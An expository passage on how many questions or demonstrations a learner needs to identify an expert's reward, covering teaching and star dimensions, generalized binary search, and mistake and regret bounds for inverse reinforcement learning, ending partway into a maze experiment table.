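*On the Complexity of Teaching* (Goldman and Kearns, 1992) defines the teaching dimension. Suppose a teacher knows the true hypothesis and chooses which questions and answers to show a learner. The teaching dimension is the number of answers the teacher needs to rule out every other hypothesis when the true one is the hardest to teach. For the price it is 2, because a refusal at 511 coins and an acceptance at 512 leave only one possibility. For one wanted object it is 1, because the teacher can show the expert walking to it.

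In the worst case, a learner needs at least as many answers as a teacher, because the answers it collects must also single out the true hypothesis. But a class that is very easy to teach can be very slow to learn, as the object example shows. Adding or removing one hypothesis can also change the teaching dimension greatly. If the expert in that example might want nothing at all, the teaching dimension rises from 1 to 1,024, because the teacher must show that the expert refuses every object. Goldman and Kearns prove that whenever the teaching dimension has its largest possible value, |H| − 1, removing a single hypothesis reduces it to 1.

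The extended teaching dimension partly fixes this by also considering patterns of answers that no hypothesis fits completely. If exactly one of 1,024 objects is wanted, no hypothesis fits a refusal of every object, but a learner that hears only refusals needs 1,023 of them to narrow the candidates to one. *Classifying the Arithmetical Complexity of Teaching Models* (2016) credits Hegedüs with showing that this version is closely related to the number of questions a learner needs.

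The star number, from Hanneke and Yang (2014), *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning*, measures how much of the one-at-a-time pattern a class contains. It is the largest number *s* for which the class has a central hypothesis and *s* questions such that, for each question, some other hypothesis differs from the central one on that question but not on the rest. For the 1,024 objects it is 1,023. For the price it is 2, because if the true price is 512, any other price that changes the answer at 600 coins also changes it at 512. If the expert instead accepts any temperature within some range, and the range can be arbitrarily narrow, the star number is infinite. If the range must cover at least a tenth of the scale, the star number is between 20 and 22.

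Hanneke and Yang let the learner answer a fraction ε of questions wrongly and assume the least favourable distribution of questions. Without noise, the learner must ask at least the smaller of *s* and 1/ε questions, and needs at most about *s* log(1/ε), ignoring constants. If *s* is infinite, choosing questions carefully is essentially no better in the worst case than choosing them at random. If each answer the learner receives is wrong with probability β, the bounds grow by a factor of about 1/(1 − 2β)², which is 25 at β = 0.4 and 100 at β = 0.45.

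They also found that the star number stops mattering if answers to many questions may be nearly coin flips. Most of the answers are then needed to average out the noise, and classes with the same VC dimension need roughly the same number. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of questions for which every combination of answers fits some hypothesis.

The eluder dimension, introduced by Russo and Van Roy, is the length of the longest sequence of questions in which the earlier answers never settle the next one. It applies to learners that don't control the order of the questions. Suppose the price is 1,024 and the offers are 1 coin, then 2, then 3. Each refusal leaves open whether the expert would accept one coin more, so the sequence can last for 1,023 questions. A learner that chose its own offers would need 10. *Understanding the Eluder Dimension* (Li, Foster and colleagues, 2021)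 compares the eluder dimension with the star number.

| Class | Hypotheses | Questions needed, worst case | Teaching dimension | Star number | Eluder dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A price from 1 to 1,024 | 1,024 | 10 | 2 | 2 | 1,023 |
| Exactly one of 1,024 objects | 1,024 | 1,023 | 1 | 1,023 | 1,023 |
| One of 1,024 objects, or none | 1,025 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1,024 |

For yes/no answers, Li and colleagues prove that a class of hypotheses can have a very large eluder dimension only if it contains a large pattern like the one in the price example or the one in the single-object example.

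### Generalized binary search

For a class that has no natural order, the obvious strategy is to imitate halving as closely as possible. Generalized binary search, also called the splitting algorithm, repeats three steps:

1. For each available question, count how many of the surviving hypotheses would answer "yes" and how many "no".
2. Ask the question with the most even split.
3. Discard every hypothesis that disagrees with the answer, and stop when one remains.

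The method is greedy, meaning it looks only one question ahead. Hyafil and Rivest showed that finding the best complete plan is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on all large problems.

Nowak gives two conditions under which the greedy method needs only a constant times log N questions. There must be some mix of questions for which the answer is "yes" about as often as "no" under every hypothesis. It must also be possible to get from any question to any other in steps that each change the answer under only a few hypotheses. The price satisfies both conditions if the learner may also offer 0 and 1,024 coins, and Nowak's theorem then guarantees at most 18 questions, compared with the 10 that halving uses. The single objects fail the first condition, because under most hypotheses the answer to nearly every question is "no". For them the theorem guarantees only that about 7,100 questions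 are enough, which doesn't help because there are only 1,024 to ask.

Dasgupta's guarantee doesn't need such conditions, but it only bounds the greedy method relative to the best possible strategy for the same hypotheses and questions. If all hypotheses are equally likely and the best strategy takes Q* questions on average, the greedy method takes at most 4Q* ln |H| on average, or about 28Q* for 1,024 hypotheses.

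The idea behind the proof is that if a strategy can finish in Q* questions on average, then some question must eliminate, on average, at least roughly 1/Q* of the hypotheses. The greedy method's question does at least about as well. If this were true at every step, the number of survivors would shrink to about 1 − 1/Q* of its previous size, and would reach one after about Q* ln |H| questions. But the survivors may be harder to separate than the original class, and most of the proof goes into showing that this can't happen too often.

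The logarithm partly reflects a real gap between the greedy method and the best strategy. Dasgupta describes classes made of several clusters, each easy to search once found. A good strategy finds the right cluster first, even if other questions would initially eliminate more hypotheses. The greedy method can need far more questions than the best strategy when some hypotheses are much more likely than others. In one of his constructions with 201 hypotheses, the best strategy averages fewer than 3 questions and the greedy one at least 50.

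A similar guarantee holds in the worst case, where *Auditing* (2013) bounds the greedy method's cost by ln(|H| − 1) + 1 times the best possible, or about 8 times for 1,024 hypotheses. *Adaptive Submodularity* (2010) traces worst-case results of this kind back to 1993. Any practical method is unlikely to do much better on every class, because improving on the logarithmic factor is NP-hard, according to a proof by Chakaravarthy and colleagues cited in *Learning to search efficiently for causally near-optimal treatments* (2020).

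All these results assume that the truth is one of the hypotheses. *A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning* (2023) gives an algorithm that doesn't need this assumption and, for a fixed probability of failure, uses a number of questions within a factor of O(log |H|) of the best possible.

### Averages, and questions fixed in advance

The worst-case number of questions can be much larger than the average. For the 1,024 single objects, the worst case is 1,023 questions, only about twice the average of 512. The gap is much larger for objects on a circle. With 1,000 objects, the worst case is 1,000 questions, but Dasgupta's formula gives an average of at most about 42 if all the possible patterns are equally likely. The average is low because most straight lines cut off a large arc, so a few well-spaced questions usually find one accepted object and one rejected object, and two rounds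 of halving then locate the ends of the arc.

Even on average, some classes take far more questions than the counting bound. Suppose the expert wants exactly 10 of 1,000 objects and the learner can test them one at a time. The counting bound is 78 questions. Dasgupta proves that every strategy needs at least 125 on average, and a direct calculation gives an average of about 910, because the learner must keep testing until it has found nearly all ten.

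An average also depends on how likely each hypothesis is. If the learner thinks all the patterns on the circle are equally likely, but the actual expert accepts only a single object, the figure of 42 doesn't apply to that expert. Dasgupta uses the probabilities only to average the counts. A poor choice of probabilities makes his learner ask more questions, but it still always ends with the correct hypothesis.

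The counts so far also assume that the learner sees each answer before choosing the next question. This may be impractical if every question means building an environment and waiting for a demonstration. Fixing all the questions in advance can require many more of them. Only an offer of 511 coins can distinguish a price of 511 from a price of 512, and the same is true of every other pair of neighbouring prices, so a fixed list has to include every offer from 1 to 1,023. A learner that chooses each offer after seeing the previous answer needs 10. Asking in two rounds is a reasonable compromise that takes 62 offers: 31 evenly spaced offers narrow the price to a group of 32, and another 31 identify it.

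In other cases, the learner can fix the questions in advance without needing more of them. If an environment has room for all 1,024 objects, the learner can number them in binary from 0 to 1,023 and build ten environments. In the *j*th environment, objects whose *j*th digit is 1 go on the right and the others go on the left. The expert's ten choices give the binary digits of the number of the object it wants, and the demonstrations can take place in any order or all at once.

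Goldman and Kearns call a fixed list of questions that distinguishes every hypothesis from every other a universal identification sequence. Its length is at least the teaching dimension, because a teacher may choose different questions for each hypothesis.

### What "the size of the class" can mean

The "size" of a hypothesis class can mean at least three things, so the common claim that the number of questions grows with it is ambiguous.

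The simplest measure of the size of a hypothesis space is the number of hypotheses in it. If the learner can test only one hypothesis at a time, the number of questions grows in proportion to that size, so a thousand times as many hypotheses require a thousand times as many questions.

We can also measure the size of a hypothesis class by the length of a description. Writing down one of N hypotheses takes about log₂ N bits, so a reward that needs a 100-bit description is one of up to 2¹⁰⁰ candidates, or about 10³⁰. If every question can halve the class, 100 questions are enough, and each extra bit adds one more. If the learner has to test the candidates one at a time, each extra bit doubles the number of questions.

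The third meaning is dimension, of which there are several kinds. In the grid example, the number of unknown rewards, *d*, gave *d* log(1/ε). Li and colleagues show that the eluder dimension grows in the same way when the reward is a weighted sum of *d* features. The VC dimension is less helpful here because it is 1 both for the price and for exactly one wanted object, although finding the price takes 10 questions and finding the object takes 1,023. The two classes also have the same number of hypotheses and the same description length. Of the quantities in the table, only the star number is larger for the class that needs more questions.

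A small change to a reward's formula can greatly increase the number of answers needed to identify it. Suppose a reward is a weighted sum of ten features plus a constant, but is set to zero whenever that total is negative. This class still has only 11 parameters, but a reward in it can be zero nearly everywhere and positive only in a small region. For parameters of length at most 1 and an accuracy of 0.01, a theorem by Li and colleagues implies that there are at least 25⁵, or about 9.8 million, test situations and as many candidate rewards, with each reward noticeably different from zero in only one of the situations. A learner restricted to those situations would have to try almost all of them in the worst case.

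## Environments built by the learner, and environments set by others

The questions a learner can ask depend on how much control it has over the expert's environment. Suppose there are *d* unknown rewards and the tolerated error is ε. At one extreme, a learner that can build any environment needs O(log(*d*/ε)) demonstrations. At the other, a learner that takes tasks as they come, and sees a demonstration only when it gets one wrong, may make O(*d*² log(*d*/ε)) mistakes. Most of the difference arises because the two bounds count different things, and a better algorithm than the original one removes much of the rest.

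### Building any dynamics

Amin and Singh start with a learner that may connect a fixed set of *d* states in any way. Each state has the same reward in every environment, and a demonstration is a full policy. Their algorithm uses only two actions and has two stages.

In the first stage, the learner finds the best state with a knockout tournament. It pairs up the states and lets the expert stay in its current state or move to the other state in the pair. If the expert stays in *s*, then *s* is worth at least as much as its partner. One environment can hold *d*/2 pairs, so log₂ *d* demonstrations leave one state. A second tournament finds the worst state in the same way.

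The second stage is the binary search with gambles from the previous section, except that the learner builds the gambles into the dynamics and so tests all the other states at once. The learner makes the best and worst states impossible to leave. In every other state, one action keeps the expert there, and the other leads to the best state with probability *p* and to the worst state otherwise. The expert's choice shows whether the state's canonical reward is above or below *p*.

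Suppose four states have rewards (1, 2, 3, 4), and the tournaments have found that state 4 is best and state 1 worst. In state 2, a gamble with *p* = 0.5 is worth 2.5 per step, so the expert gambles, and the state's canonical reward is below 0.5. With *p* = 0.25 the gamble is worth 1.75, so the expert stays. With *p* = 0.375 it is worth 2.125, so the expert gambles again. The canonical reward of state 2 therefore lies between 0.25 and 0.375, and its true value is 1/3. State 3 has its own search in the same three environments.

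For 1,024 states and ε = 0.01, each of the two tournaments takes 10 demonstrations. Seven rounds of gambles then narrow every reward to a range of width 1/128, so any value in that range is within 0.01 of the truth. (Six rounds are enough if the learner guesses the midpoint.) The total is 27 demonstrations, or 47 for about a million states. The winners and losers of the opening round are different states, so the two tournaments can continue side by side in the same environments, which reduces the total for 1,024 states to 17.

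Across these 27 demonstrations, the expert makes about 9,200 choices that the learner uses, with 1,023 in each of the two tournaments and 1,022 in each of the seven rounds of gambles. The method never repeats a question, so one mistake in a gamble makes the search for that state go wrong, and one mistake in a tournament can distort the scale for every state.

The environments are also strange. An experimenter can add walls to a mouse's maze but can't make one step in the bottom corner end in the top corner. The gambles require moves like that from nearly every state. Amin and Singh call such complete control unrealistic, but their theorem shows that, in principle, a few demonstrations are enough to remove experimental unidentifiability.

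### Changing the task reward instead of the dynamics

Amin and colleagues need no new dynamics or tournaments if the learner can set the task reward. The expert's private reward θ is again 0 in the reference state and between −1 and 1 in every other state. Every demonstration uses the same environment and starts in a random state. In each state other than the reference, one action keeps the expert in place and the other moves the expert to the reference state, which the expert can never leave.

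An expert in state *s* stays if θ(*s*) plus the task reward for *s* is positive and leaves if it is negative. The learner first sets the task reward to 0, so the expert's choice shows the sign of θ(*s*). If the expert stays, the learner next sets the task reward for *s* to −0.5, which shows whether θ(*s*) is above 0.5, and so on. The learner sees how much time the expert spends in each state, which is zero if the expert leaves at once, so each demonstration shows whether the expert stays or leaves in every state.

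After *k* demonstrations each reward lies in a range of width 2/2^*k*, and the midpoint is off by at most 1/2^*k*. Seven demonstrations are enough for ε = 0.01 with any number of states, because the bound O(log(1/ε)) doesn't depend on *d*. The tournaments are unnecessary because the task reward already supplies a scale. However, the learner must know limits on the private rewards in advance (here −1 and 1) and be able to attach a separate bonus or penalty to every state.

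### Tasks that the learner does not choose

In the opposite setting, the learner does not choose the tasks. Each task consists of an environment and a task reward, both known to the learner, and an adversary may choose them. The learner proposes a policy for each task. The expert gives a demonstration only when the learner makes a mistake, meaning that the policy's value is more than ε below the best possible. Amin and colleagues bound the number of mistakes over an unlimited sequence of tasks.

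A policy in a given environment can be described by a list *x* of the shares of discounted time it spends in each state. Its value is (θ + R)·*x*, where θ is the unknown reward and R is the task reward, so the learner only has to pick the list with the largest product. The number of possible policies is enormous but doesn't affect the bound, which depends on the dimension *d*. Because the reference state drops out, *d* is one less than the number of states. If the reward is instead a weighted sum of features, *d* is the number of features. A problem with a million states and ten features then has *d* = 10, although the learner has to use ε/*d* in place of ε because of how the theorem scales the features.

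The learner keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched ball in *d* dimensions, that always contains θ. Its guess *c* is the centre of the ellipsoid, and it proposes the best policy for *c* + R. Suppose this policy has the list *x* and turns out to be a mistake, and the expert demonstrates a policy with the list *x*\*. Two facts follow:

(θ + R)·(*x*\* − *x*) > ε, because the proposal was a mistake, and

(*c* + R)·(*x*\* − *x*) ≤ 0, because the proposal was the best policy for the guess.

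Subtracting the second from the first gives (θ − *c*)·(*x*\* − *x*) > ε, so θ lies on a known side of a hyperplane through the centre. The task reward cancels, so the argument works however large that reward is. The learner discards the other half of the ellipsoid and encloses the remaining half in the smallest possible ellipsoid, whose centre becomes the new guess.

The proof of the mistake bound compares how fast the volume shrinks with how small it can get. By a standard result, each cut multiplies the volume by at most e^(−1/(2(*d* + 1))). Any candidate θ′ that a cut removes satisfies (θ′ − *c*)·(*x*\* − *x*) < 0, so (θ − θ′)·(*x*\* − *x*) is greater than ε. The absolute values of the entries of *x*\* − *x* sum to at most 2, so θ′ must differ from θ by more than ε/2 in at least one component. Candidates within ε/2 of θ in every component therefore always survive. They include a ball of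 radius ε/4 even if θ lies at a corner of the allowed range, so the volume never falls below that of the ball.

The learner starts with a ball of radius √*d*, which just encloses all rewards between −1 and 1. The volume of a ball grows as the *d*th power of its radius, so the logarithm of the volume can fall by at most *d* ln(4√*d*/ε) in total. Each mistake lowers it by at least 1/(2(*d* + 1)), and the number of mistakes is therefore at most

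2*d*(*d* + 1) ln(4√*d*/ε).

For *d* = 10 and ε = 0.1 this is about 1,065. Reducing ε to 0.01 raises it only to about 1,570, because ε appears inside the logarithm. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Contextual MDPs* (2019) reuses the proof for tasks described by a context vector, where the unknown is a matrix that converts the context into a reward.

### The adversary behind the lower bound

Amin and colleagues also prove that every learner, including one that acts at random, makes on the order of *d* log(1/ε) mistakes in the worst case. In the proof, an imaginary adversary picks the tasks.

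Suppose the expert has a private value between −1 and 1, drawn at random, for each of ten objects. In each task, the learner must decide whether to fetch one object. The first ten tasks have no task reward, so the learner has to guess whether the expert likes each object, and any method is wrong about half the time. The learner then knows, roughly, the sign of every value. The adversary next attaches a fee of 0.5 to each object the expert likes and a bonus of 0.5 to each one it dislikes, so the learner again has to guess whether the expert wants each object. Every pass through the objects halves the range in which each value could lie, and the adversary then sets new fees and bonuses that make every decision a coin flip again.

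The passes end when the ranges are about as small as ε, because a wrong choice then loses too little reward to count as a mistake. The full proof also allows for small errors that the expert lets pass without a demonstration, and it guarantees at least *d*/4 mistakes on average in each of ⌊log₂(2/(5ε))⌋ passes. For *d* = 10 and ε = 0.1, there are two such passes and so at least five mistakes on average. Because this is an average over random values, for any given learner some particular set of values must cause at least that many mistakes. Each of these tasks corresponds to an environment with *d* + 1 states and two actions, so the result applies to sequential decisions as well as to the geometric version.

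The adversary's fees and bonuses are the same ones that a learner in control would choose for its binary search. The only difference is that a learner in control tests every state in each demonstration, while each of the adversary's tasks tests one state. For ten rewards and ε = 0.1, the learner in control needs four demonstrations of ten yes/no answers each, or 40 answers in total. With the adversary, the learner gets much the same information from about 40 tasks and gets roughly half of them wrong. The counting bound from the previous section requires at least 34 yes/no answers in either case.

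The learner needs about *d* log(1/ε) answers whether it builds the environments or others set them. When it builds them, it needs only log(1/ε) demonstrations because each one contains *d* answers. The same conversion applies to Amin and Singh's bound, whose 27 demonstrations contained 9,200 answers. If the expert could give only one answer per demonstration, the number of demonstrations would still depend on *d*, even with complete control over the dynamics.

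### From *d*² to *d*

The ellipsoid algorithm's extra factor of *d* arises because the learner stores what it knows as an ellipsoid. A cut through the centre removes half of the ellipsoid, but the learner then encloses the remaining half in a new ellipsoid, which restores most of the discarded volume. In ten dimensions, the new ellipsoid is guaranteed to be at least 4.4% smaller than the old one. The exact reduction is 4.9%, so a tighter analysis of the same step wouldn't help much.

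A learner could instead keep the exact consistent set and use its centre of gravity as the guess. By a theorem of Grünbaum, any flat cut through the centre of gravity of a convex set leaves at least a fraction 1/e of the volume, about 37%, on each side. Every mistake therefore removes at least 37% of the volume in any number of dimensions. The rest of Amin and colleagues' proof still applies. The set starts as a cube of side 2 and always contains a cube of side at least ε/2, so the number of mistakes is at most

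*d* ln(4/ε) / 0.459, or about 2.18 *d* ln(4/ε).

This matches the lower bound up to a constant factor. The table compares the bounds for ε = 0.1, where *d* is the number of unknown rewards.

| *d* | Demonstrations, if the learner sets the task rewards | Mistakes any learner can be forced to make | Mistakes at most, centre of gravity | Mistakes at most, ellipsoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 5 | 80 | 1,065 |
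| 100 | 4 | 50 | 804 | 121,000 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 500 | 8,040 | 14,300,000 |

The ellipsoid is much easier to compute with, since the learner stores only a centre and a matrix. Finding an exact centre of gravity is hard in many dimensions, but an approximate one is enough. *Contextual Recommendations and Low-Regret Cutting-Plane Algorithms* (Gollapudi, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2021) uses approximate versions of Grünbaum's theorem in this way for a closely related problem. In its example, a navigation service recommends a route and then sees which route the user takes. The user weighs travel time, traffic and turns in a fixed way unknown to the service.

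Most of the recent progress is on this related problem, usually called online inverse linear optimization. Unlike in the setting above, the learner sees the expert's choice after every task and aims to minimize its total loss, the sum of all shortfalls, however small. A mistake bound doesn't count losses below ε, which can add up. Over 10,000 tasks with ε = 0.1, a learner that makes no mistakes could still lose up to 1,000 in total.

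Gollapudi and colleagues used centres of gravity to prove that total loss grows at most like *d* log T over T tasks. They also gave a method whose total loss stays finite but may be exponential in *d*. For several years nobody knew whether a finite bound could be reasonably small, until a series of papers settled the question in 2026. The table gives growth rates without constants, for preferences and actions that are vectors of length at most 1.

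| Method | Total loss after T tasks | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Gollapudi and colleagues, centre of gravity | *d* log T | polynomial |
| *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (2025) | *d* log T | about *d*² steps per task, plus a projection |
| *Multiscale Reward Hedging from Correct Demonstrations* (2026) | *d* | exponential in *d* |
| Cai, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret* | *d* | about *d*² steps per task |
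| Sakaue (2026), in *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* | √*d* on average | no polynomial bound known |
| Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization* | √*d* | polynomial |

No method can guarantee a total loss that beats √*d* by more than a constant factor. Suppose the expert's *d* weights are each 1/√*d* or −1/√*d*, with random signs, and each of the first *d* tasks offers two opposite actions along a new feature. On average, the learner is wrong on half of these tasks and loses 2/√*d* each time, for a total of √*d*.

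Cai and colleagues' method keeps a guess at the reward and a matrix recording how thoroughly the learner has explored each direction. After every task on which the learner and the expert differ, the guess moves towards what the expert's choice implies, taking longer steps in less explored directions. The total loss depends on the sum of the squared step lengths, measured on the scale that the matrix sets. In one dimension, the usual matrix update makes these squares shrink like 1/*t*, so their sum grows like log *T*. Scaling the update differently makes them shrink like 1/*t*², so the sum stays bounded. A system of AI agents found this proof from a single prompt, and the human authors verified it.

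The remaining factor of √*d* arose because adjustments to the matrix were permanent, so each one had to be small. Gupta and colleagues cancel an adjustment once the guess has moved far enough along its direction, which lets them make much larger adjustments. Their bound on the total loss is 13√*d*, for any number of tasks.

Amin and colleagues let each of the *d* rewards lie anywhere between −1 and 1, so the reward vector can have length √*d* and the bound becomes about 13*d*, or 130 for *d* = 10. Known task rewards don't affect the bound, because they cancel as they do in the ellipsoid proof. Amin and colleagues' adversary shows why the total loss can stay finite when the number of mistakes grows with log(1/ε). Each pass through the objects produces about as many wrong choices as the one before, but each wrong choice loses only half as much reward. The losses add up to about *d*/2 on average,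 however many passes there are.

A learner can therefore make endless tiny errors and still have a small total loss, and Sakaue says that his result doesn't limit the number of wrong recommendations. A total loss of 130 allows up to 1,300 errors of size 0.1, far more than the limit of 80 from the centre-of-gravity argument. The methods in the table also require the expert to show its choice after every task. If the main goal is to limit demonstrations, the mistake bound is the relevant one.

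The dependence on *d* can be weaker still if the learner knows more about the reward. *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization* (Sakaue, 2026) shows that the total loss grows only like log *d* if the weights are nonnegative and add up to 1. It also shows that when experts sometimes choose badly, the extra loss grows with the square root of the value those experts lose.

### Single runs instead of policies

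All the mistake bounds so far assume that a demonstration reveals exactly how much time the expert's policy spends in each state, but a single run is only one random sample of the policy's behavior. Amin and colleagues extend the ellipsoid algorithm to single runs, but they have to change the rules of the problem to do so.

First, the expert judges the learner's individual actions rather than its total reward, because a good policy can have an unlucky run. An action counts as a mistake if it leaves the learner more than ε worse off than the best action would have, even with perfect play afterwards. Second, the expert starts its demonstration in the state where the learner went wrong, because a run from the usual starting point might never reach that state. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, a run of 48 steps is long enough, since later rewards hardly count.

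A cut based on a single run could remove the true reward from the ellipsoid by chance. The learner therefore collects a batch of mistakes, averages the expert's runs and makes one cut. The batch has to be large enough for the random error in the average to be well below ε, so its size grows like 1/ε². The total number of mistakes is then of the order of *d*²/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the bound for exact demonstrations by about half and this one more than a hundredfold.

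Cutting through the centre of gravity would reduce *d*² to *d* here too, but the factor 1/ε², which comes from randomness in the dynamics, would remain. If each action always has the same outcome, an expert with a fixed policy produces the same run every time, so one run from the problem state shows the expert's behaviour exactly, apart from the steps after the cutoff. The learner can then make a cut after every mistake, and the dependence on ε is logarithmic again.

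### Few mistakes without identification

A learner can make few mistakes without identifying the reward. Suppose every task is the corridor with the coin on cell 5, and the learner keeps a separate reward estimate for each of the 25 states, all starting at zero. Each cut changes the estimates only for the five states that can occur while the coin is on cell 5. After some mistakes, the learner walks right to cell 5, stays there, and needs no more demonstrations, but its estimates for the other 20 states are still zero. If the coin moves to cell 1 after a million tasks, those estimates don't favor any direction. This is consistent with the bound, which limits how many mistakes the learner makes but not when it makes them.

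By contrast, the adversary from the lower bound sets tasks that cause many mistakes, but by the end the learner knows every reward to within roughly ε. The learner gains more information from hard tasks than from easy ones. Cai and colleagues similarly point out that a learner can keep its total loss low, recommending about as well as the expert, without identifying the expert's objective, because some objectives lead to the same choices in every task the learner faces.

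As the section on equivalent rewards explained, a learner that could no longer make a mistake in any possible task would know every reward to within ε. But a learner that doesn't choose its tasks can't make sure it reaches that point, and it can't tell how many mistakes lie ahead. The expert therefore has to keep checking every proposal, and the bound counts only demonstrations. If 80 of 10,000 tasks lead to a demonstration, the expert still has to make 10,000 checks. Amin and colleagues point out that each check needs only a yes or no, and that the checks could stop once the learner had identified the reward.

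They also study an intermediate case in which the environment is fixed but the learner chooses the task rewards. The learner sets the task reward to minus its current guess. As in the proofs about equivalent rewards, this leaves the learner indifferent between policies while the expert still has a preference. If the guess is far off and the learner picks the wrong policy, it makes a mistake and gets a demonstration. The ellipsoid bound limits how many times this can happen, so the guess must eventually be accurate. The theorem assumes that the learner picks a wrong policy whenever it breaks a tie, because a correct choice would bring no demonstration.

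How accurate the guess becomes depends on how much the available policies differ. Take the lists *x* of *K* policies, subtract their average from each, and arrange the results as the columns of a table. The spread is the table's *d*th largest singular value, which measures how much the policies vary in the direction where they vary least. After O(*d*² log(*d*/ε)) tasks, no component of the guess is off by more than

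ε√((*K* − 1)/2) / spread.

For example, suppose the expert starts in the reference state and chooses between staying there and moving permanently to one of ten other states. There are 11 policies, the spread is 1/√11, or about 0.30, and the guarantee is about 7.4ε. To get within 0.1 of every reward under the theorem, the learner would have to set ε to about 0.0135, and the ellipsoid bound would then be about 1,500 mistakes. The theorem is too pessimistic in this case, because the guess is accurate to within ε. If any reward were off by more than that, the choice between that state and the reference state would produce a mistake. In environments with very many policies, the learner can apply the theorem to a small, varied selection of them, which keeps *K* low.

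If the spread is zero, the theorem gives no guarantee, and often there is nothing to learn. In the corridor with the coin on cell 5, every policy spends as much time on the coin's cell as at the right end, so the learner can't distinguish a reward for the coin from a reward for the right end, even if it can choose any task rewards. A second environment with the coin on cell 1 provides the missing variation. Amin and Singh also consider a learner that can't build such an environment but may find one on a fixed list.

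## Choosing from a fixed set of environments

The environment set, meaning all the environments the learner may choose from, limits what the learner can find out. For example, a learner that can only add and remove walls in a 10×10 grid has 180 places for an inner wall and therefore 2¹⁸⁰ possible mazes, but none of them contains the gambles that let an unrestricted learner measure every reward. By trying every environment, the learner would find out everything it can learn from the set, but each one requires a demonstration, so the goal is to get most of this information from a few well-chosen environments.

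### Removing as much as possible in the worst case

The consistent set is a region in a space with one dimension for each state. Amin and Singh measure the remaining ambiguity by the volume of this region, and they propose a greedy rule for reducing it. Before each demonstration, the learner scores every environment in three steps:

1. Find every policy that an expert with some reward in the consistent set might follow there.
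2. For each of these policies, work out how much volume it would remove from the consistent set.
3. Take the smallest of these amounts as the environment's score.

The learner then shows the expert the environment with the highest score. This is generalized binary search, except that it uses volumes instead of counts and the expert answers with a whole policy instead of yes or no.

In the corridor, suppose the coin's reward *a* and the right end's reward *b* each lie between −1 and 1, so the consistent set starts as a square of area 4. The coin can lie on cell 5 or cell 1, and a demonstration gives the expert's action in all five cells. With the coin on cell 5, the demonstration reveals only whether *a* + *b* is positive, which removes an area of 2 either way. With the coin on cell 1, the expert might go left everywhere, go right everywhere, avoid both ends, or choose differently in different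 cells. The largest region consistent with one of these policies has area 1.36, so any demonstration there removes at least 2.64. The greedy rule therefore starts with the coin on cell 1.

If the expert goes left everywhere, only rewards with *a* ≥ 0 and *b* ≤ 0.729*a* remain. Repeating this environment would not remove any more rewards, so the coin goes to cell 5 next. If the expert then walks right, this removes another 0.5 and leaves the wedge −*a* ≤ *b* ≤ 0.729*a* from the earlier example.

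The same answer with the coin on cell 5 would have removed an area of 2 at the start, but it removes only 0.5 after the other demonstration. An answer can only remove rewards that are still in the consistent set, and that set never grows, so an answer never removes more volume later than it would have earlier. This kind of diminishing returns is called submodularity.

Submodularity lets Amin and Singh compare the greedy rule with the best possible strategy. Let OPT be the volume that the best strategy is sure to remove with *n* environments, whatever the expert's reward. Let V be the volume of all the rewards the learner considers at the start. They prove that the greedy rule removes at least OPT − ε after

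*n* ln(OPT/ε) ≤ *n* ln(V/ε)

demonstrations. Here ε is a volume, not an error in a single reward.

Let the shortfall be OPT minus the volume removed so far. Suppose that in every environment the expert could give some answer that removed less than 1/*n* of the shortfall. If the best strategy received these answers in all *n* of its environments, then by submodularity they would together remove less than the whole shortfall, so the best strategy would miss OPT, which is a contradiction. (If no single reward fits all these answers, they remove every reward, which is also a contradiction.) So some environment always removes at least 1/*n* of the shortfall, whatever the expert does, and the greedy rule finds one at least as good. After B demonstrations the shortfall is at most OPT · e^(−B/*n*), and setting this equal to ε gives the theorem.

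### How much the guarantee promises

The extra factor in the guarantee can be large even though it is a logarithm, because it is the logarithm of a volume, and volumes in many dimensions can be enormous. With 100 states and rewards between −10 and 10, V is 20¹⁰⁰. If the learner tolerates an extra volume the size of a cube with sides of 0.1, then ε is 0.1¹⁰⁰ and the factor is 100 ln 200, or about 530. Each additional state adds about 5.3.

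The learner may therefore need 530 greedy choices for every environment that the best strategy uses. With 100 states and five actions, there are 5¹⁰⁰ possible policies, so no demonstration is sure to shrink the volume by more than that factor. Even the best strategy then needs at least four environments to reduce the volume from 20¹⁰⁰ to 0.1¹⁰⁰. If four are enough, the theorem's upper bound for the greedy rule is about 2,100.

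Accepting a larger ε reduces the factor but makes the guarantee very weak. For example, 25 greedy choices could leave up to e⁻⁵, or 0.7%, of V more than the best strategy with five environments would. In about 100 dimensions, a cube shrinks to 0.7% of its volume when its sides go from 20 to 19, so the learner might have learned almost nothing about any particular reward.

A region with a tiny volume can still allow a large error, because it may be long in one direction. Suppose the learner knows 99 rewards to within a range of 0.095 and knows only that the last one is between −10 and 10. The region has the same volume as a cube with sides of about 0.1. If the last reward is for the coin, the learner still can't tell whether the expert wants the coin.

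Some of this length is harmless. A constant reward fits any behaviour, so the consistent set always contains the line from a reward of −10 everywhere to 10 everywhere. But volume does not separate this harmless ambiguity from ambiguity about the coin.

Amin and Singh's proof also works for other measures of size, including the number of candidates. If each of 100 states has a reward of either 0 or 1, there are 2¹⁰⁰ candidates. Allowing the greedy rule to leave one more candidate than the best strategy gives a factor of ln 2¹⁰⁰, or about 69. With 1,024 candidates, the factor is about 7, so the guarantee is most useful when the learner starts with a short list of plausible rewards. The guarantee also compares the greedy rule only with strategies that choose from the same set of environments. If the set contains only corridors with the coin on cell 5, the greedy rule matches the best strategy,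 but neither identifies the true reward.

The greedy rule is also impractical to apply exactly, because the learner would have to examine every available environment and every reward in the consistent set, and compute volumes in 100 dimensions. Amin and Singh note that this is impossible without special assumptions about the environments or rewards. In their experiments, they instead drew ten random mazes before each choice and estimated the volumes from 1,000 random samples of the consistent set. If the learner finds the best policy for each sample in each maze, it solves 10,000 small planning problems per choice. The theorem doesn't cover this approximate version.

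### The 10×10 maze

The approximate rule still worked well. Amin and Singh simulated an expert in a 10×10 grid with a reward of 10 on one square, 1 on five others and 0 on the rest, and a discount factor of 0.8. The learner could place walls to make different mazes, and saw the expert's full policy in each one. Its error was the largest difference between the true and estimated reward on any square, averaged over 20 simulations.

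| Method | Mazes | Error |
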